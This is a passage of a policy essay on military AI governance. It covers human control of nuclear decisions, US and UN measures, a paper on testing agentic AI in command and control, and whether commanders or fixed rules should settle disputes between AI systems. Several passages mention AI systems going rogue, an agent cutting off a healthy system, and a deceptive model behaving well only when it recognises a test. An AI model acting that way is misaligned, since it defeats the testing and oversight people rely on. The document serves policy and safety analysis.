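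Congress may set firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft, which is not binding unless it becomes law, would require a way for people to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. These measures would help officers act during a dispute and help investigators afterwards, but none of them ranks one AI system above another.

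### Rules for nuclear command

For a few years, American policy on human control covered both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information behind it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A framework issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024 prohibited uses of AI that would remove that person.

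The word "informing" extended the policy to disputes between warning systems. If a program discards one sensor's data because another program has flagged that sensor as compromised, it changes what the president learns, even though it cannot launch anything.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum. NSPM-11 also rescinded "associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. Its unclassified text contains no nuclear rule to replace the old one. Congress had separately declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. That declaration is law, but it states a policy and gives officers no procedure to follow.

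The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban.

#### The US-China statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can enforce or easily verify this political declaration. It also covers only the final decision, so a leader who personally orders a launch after reading a false warning from a rogue system would still comply with it. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 covers major military AI decisions more broadly, but it has the same weakness as long as neither side explains how it will work.

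The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published the same month, argues for cooperative security agreements that turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

To help in a dispute between AI systems, a safeguard would have to cover information as well as launch authority. For example, both states could promise never to act on a warning of attack until officers had confirmed it through a sensor feed that no AI system had processed. In 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had a feed of this kind, from sensors that bypassed NORAD's computers. Neither state could check the other's compliance by satellite, so the promise would do little to reassure a suspicious rival. It could still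 benefit each state greatly, because each would have to keep the separate feed working and train officers to read it.

### The United Nations and the law of war

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security judged in July 2026 that the talks had not met their core goals, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

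States also disagree about the standard for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain's military rules require "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. An officer could meet any of these standards by choosing either of the two accused systems, as long as the choice was informed.

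In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against both. The nuclear resolution is unusual because it addresses the command systems as well as the final decision. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and neither of these sets out what to do when two systems conflict.

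Older law is more useful. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If one AI system identifies a building as a barracks and another as a school, the planner must check further if there is time.

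| Measure | Is it binding? | Rule on firing | Rule on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the US department | Appropriate human judgement; end the attack or ask the operator | Data sources that people can audit, but only for weapons |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Only if enacted | Manual control; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Monitoring data and records of how the system chose targets |
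| US-China statement, 2024 | No | Human control over nuclear use | None |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | No | Human control over nuclear use | Addresses command systems, but without a procedure |
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that proves not to be military | Verify targets as far as feasible |

### What ordinary tests miss

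Tests could make up for some of these gaps by revealing disputes before a war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far testers can do this for AI agents. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken.

| What ordinary testing assumes | Why an agent may break the assumption |
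|---|---|
| Testers can bound the possible behaviour, so a sample can stand for the rest | The agent can combine tools, memory and delegation in a huge number of ways |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent decides what to look up while it runs |
| The system's connections are fixed before use | New tools and subagents can join later |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
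| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent splits its task into smaller goals and reorders them |
| Each part behaves in the full system as it did alone | Some behaviour appears only when parts work together |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent is opaque, changes over time and leaves people less time to step in |

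Several of these failures could cause a mutual accusation or make one harder to settle. In one of the paper's examples, two staffs give the same planning system the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made an error. A security agent that treats unexpected plans as a sign of tampering could then accuse a sound system.

In another illustration, a system changes the priorities of several units. It may have received new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wants, and the output would be the same either way. A second system that observed only the output would have no good basis for judging whether the first had gone rogue.

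Test results can also look stronger than they are when runs are not independent. As with the simulated crises, 300 independent runs without a false accusation would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1%. If the runs are so similar that they provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, the limit rises to about 10%. At that false-alarm rate, both systems in the earlier example had about a 16% chance of being sound.

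#### What evidence the paper proposes

Richard and colleagues describe the case for fielding a system as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. They say the argument is the main weakness, because good test results no longer show how an agent will behave in the field. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent is safe, but could support narrower claims if they mature. The military examples in this list are invented.

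- Testers can define the missions and conditions that their evidence covers. A cyber-defence agent might have approval to protect a headquarters network but not to act on weapons links.
- They can judge the whole path an agent takes, not only the result. An agent that restores a network by cutting off a healthy system would fail, even if the network works afterwards.
- Engineers can build limits that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on revoking another system's key without an officer's signature.
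- Testers can run the same case many times and report how much the results vary, including how often one sound system accuses another.

Some of this evidence can only come from operational use, so Richard and colleagues also propose staged fielding, monitoring for changed behaviour or drifting goals, and new baselines as the system changes. Where evidence is unavailable, they want somebody to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and they want approvals to expire under fixed conditions. An armed force could, for example, have its approval to use the two systems together expire as soon as each reports the other as rogue. A named officer would then have to renew the approval before the force used them together again.

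#### Would these tests expose a dispute?

Tests would probably reveal a conflict between the systems if testers ran both together, many times, with realistic data. Testing each system alone could easily miss the conflict, because neither would have another system to flag. The proposed checks on an agent's path could also reveal that one system was preparing to cut off another before it did so.

Finding the rogue system would be harder. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour produced by several agents together is difficult to trace to any one of them. A monitor for drifting goals would add one more software report that a system is at fault, and a deceptive model might recognise the exercise and behave well. The paper also leaves open how to show that a human supervisor can cope, which is what a headquarters most needs to know. It reviews other people's methods and reports no trial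 of its own on a military system.

Test results would also go out of date quickly. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version, and that small changes in training can significantly change its behaviour. If two systems each received a new model every 30 days, staggered by 15 days, the combination would change every 15 days, and the force would have replaced the tested combination before a six-week test ended. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. That could shorten the delay, but advisers inside one company might never see the other company's system.

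### Fixed rules or a commander's discretion?

The Überlingen collision is a good argument for detailed rules. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between conflicting instructions, and their manuals supported both. A rule on precedence can also be tested, since testers can check whether a squadron stops within ten seconds but not whether it shows "appropriate" judgement. Such a rule also protects a junior officer who suspends a powerful system and turns out to be wrong.

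The argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every dispute. The right response depends on which friendly aircraft are nearby, what the enemy is doing and how the suspect systems have behaved recently. An enemy who learns a fixed rule can also plan around it, for example by attacking the older system if the rule always favours it.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the force can reach a competent officer in time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fixed rule makes the right choice in 80% of disputes. An officer would choose correctly in 90%, but the unit can reach one in only 70% of disputes. In the rest, the unit guesses and is right half the time. Relying on the officer would therefore produce the right choice in 78% of disputes, slightly less often than the fixed rule.

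- With discretion alone, the force chooses correctly in (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 50%), or 78% of disputes.
- With the fixed rule alone, it does so in 80%.
- If the officer decides when within reach and the rule applies otherwise, it does so in (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 80%), or 87%.

The combination does best, at least with these numbers, and it suggests what a useful rule would contain. The rule would name the person who decides and a deputy, specify a channel that neither system controls, and set a time limit. It would also specify what each type of weapon does until the decision arrives and when any suspension ends. It would let the officer choose which system to believe, since the officer may know something the rule's drafters did not.

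The Pentagon could write such a rule as it sets up Autonomous Warfare Command. The memo that Vincent obtained set deadlines of 4 December 2026 for sending implementation guidance to the joint force and 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers. The command could then rehearse the rule with real staffs before reaching initial capability, and change the rule if officers can't apply it in the time available.
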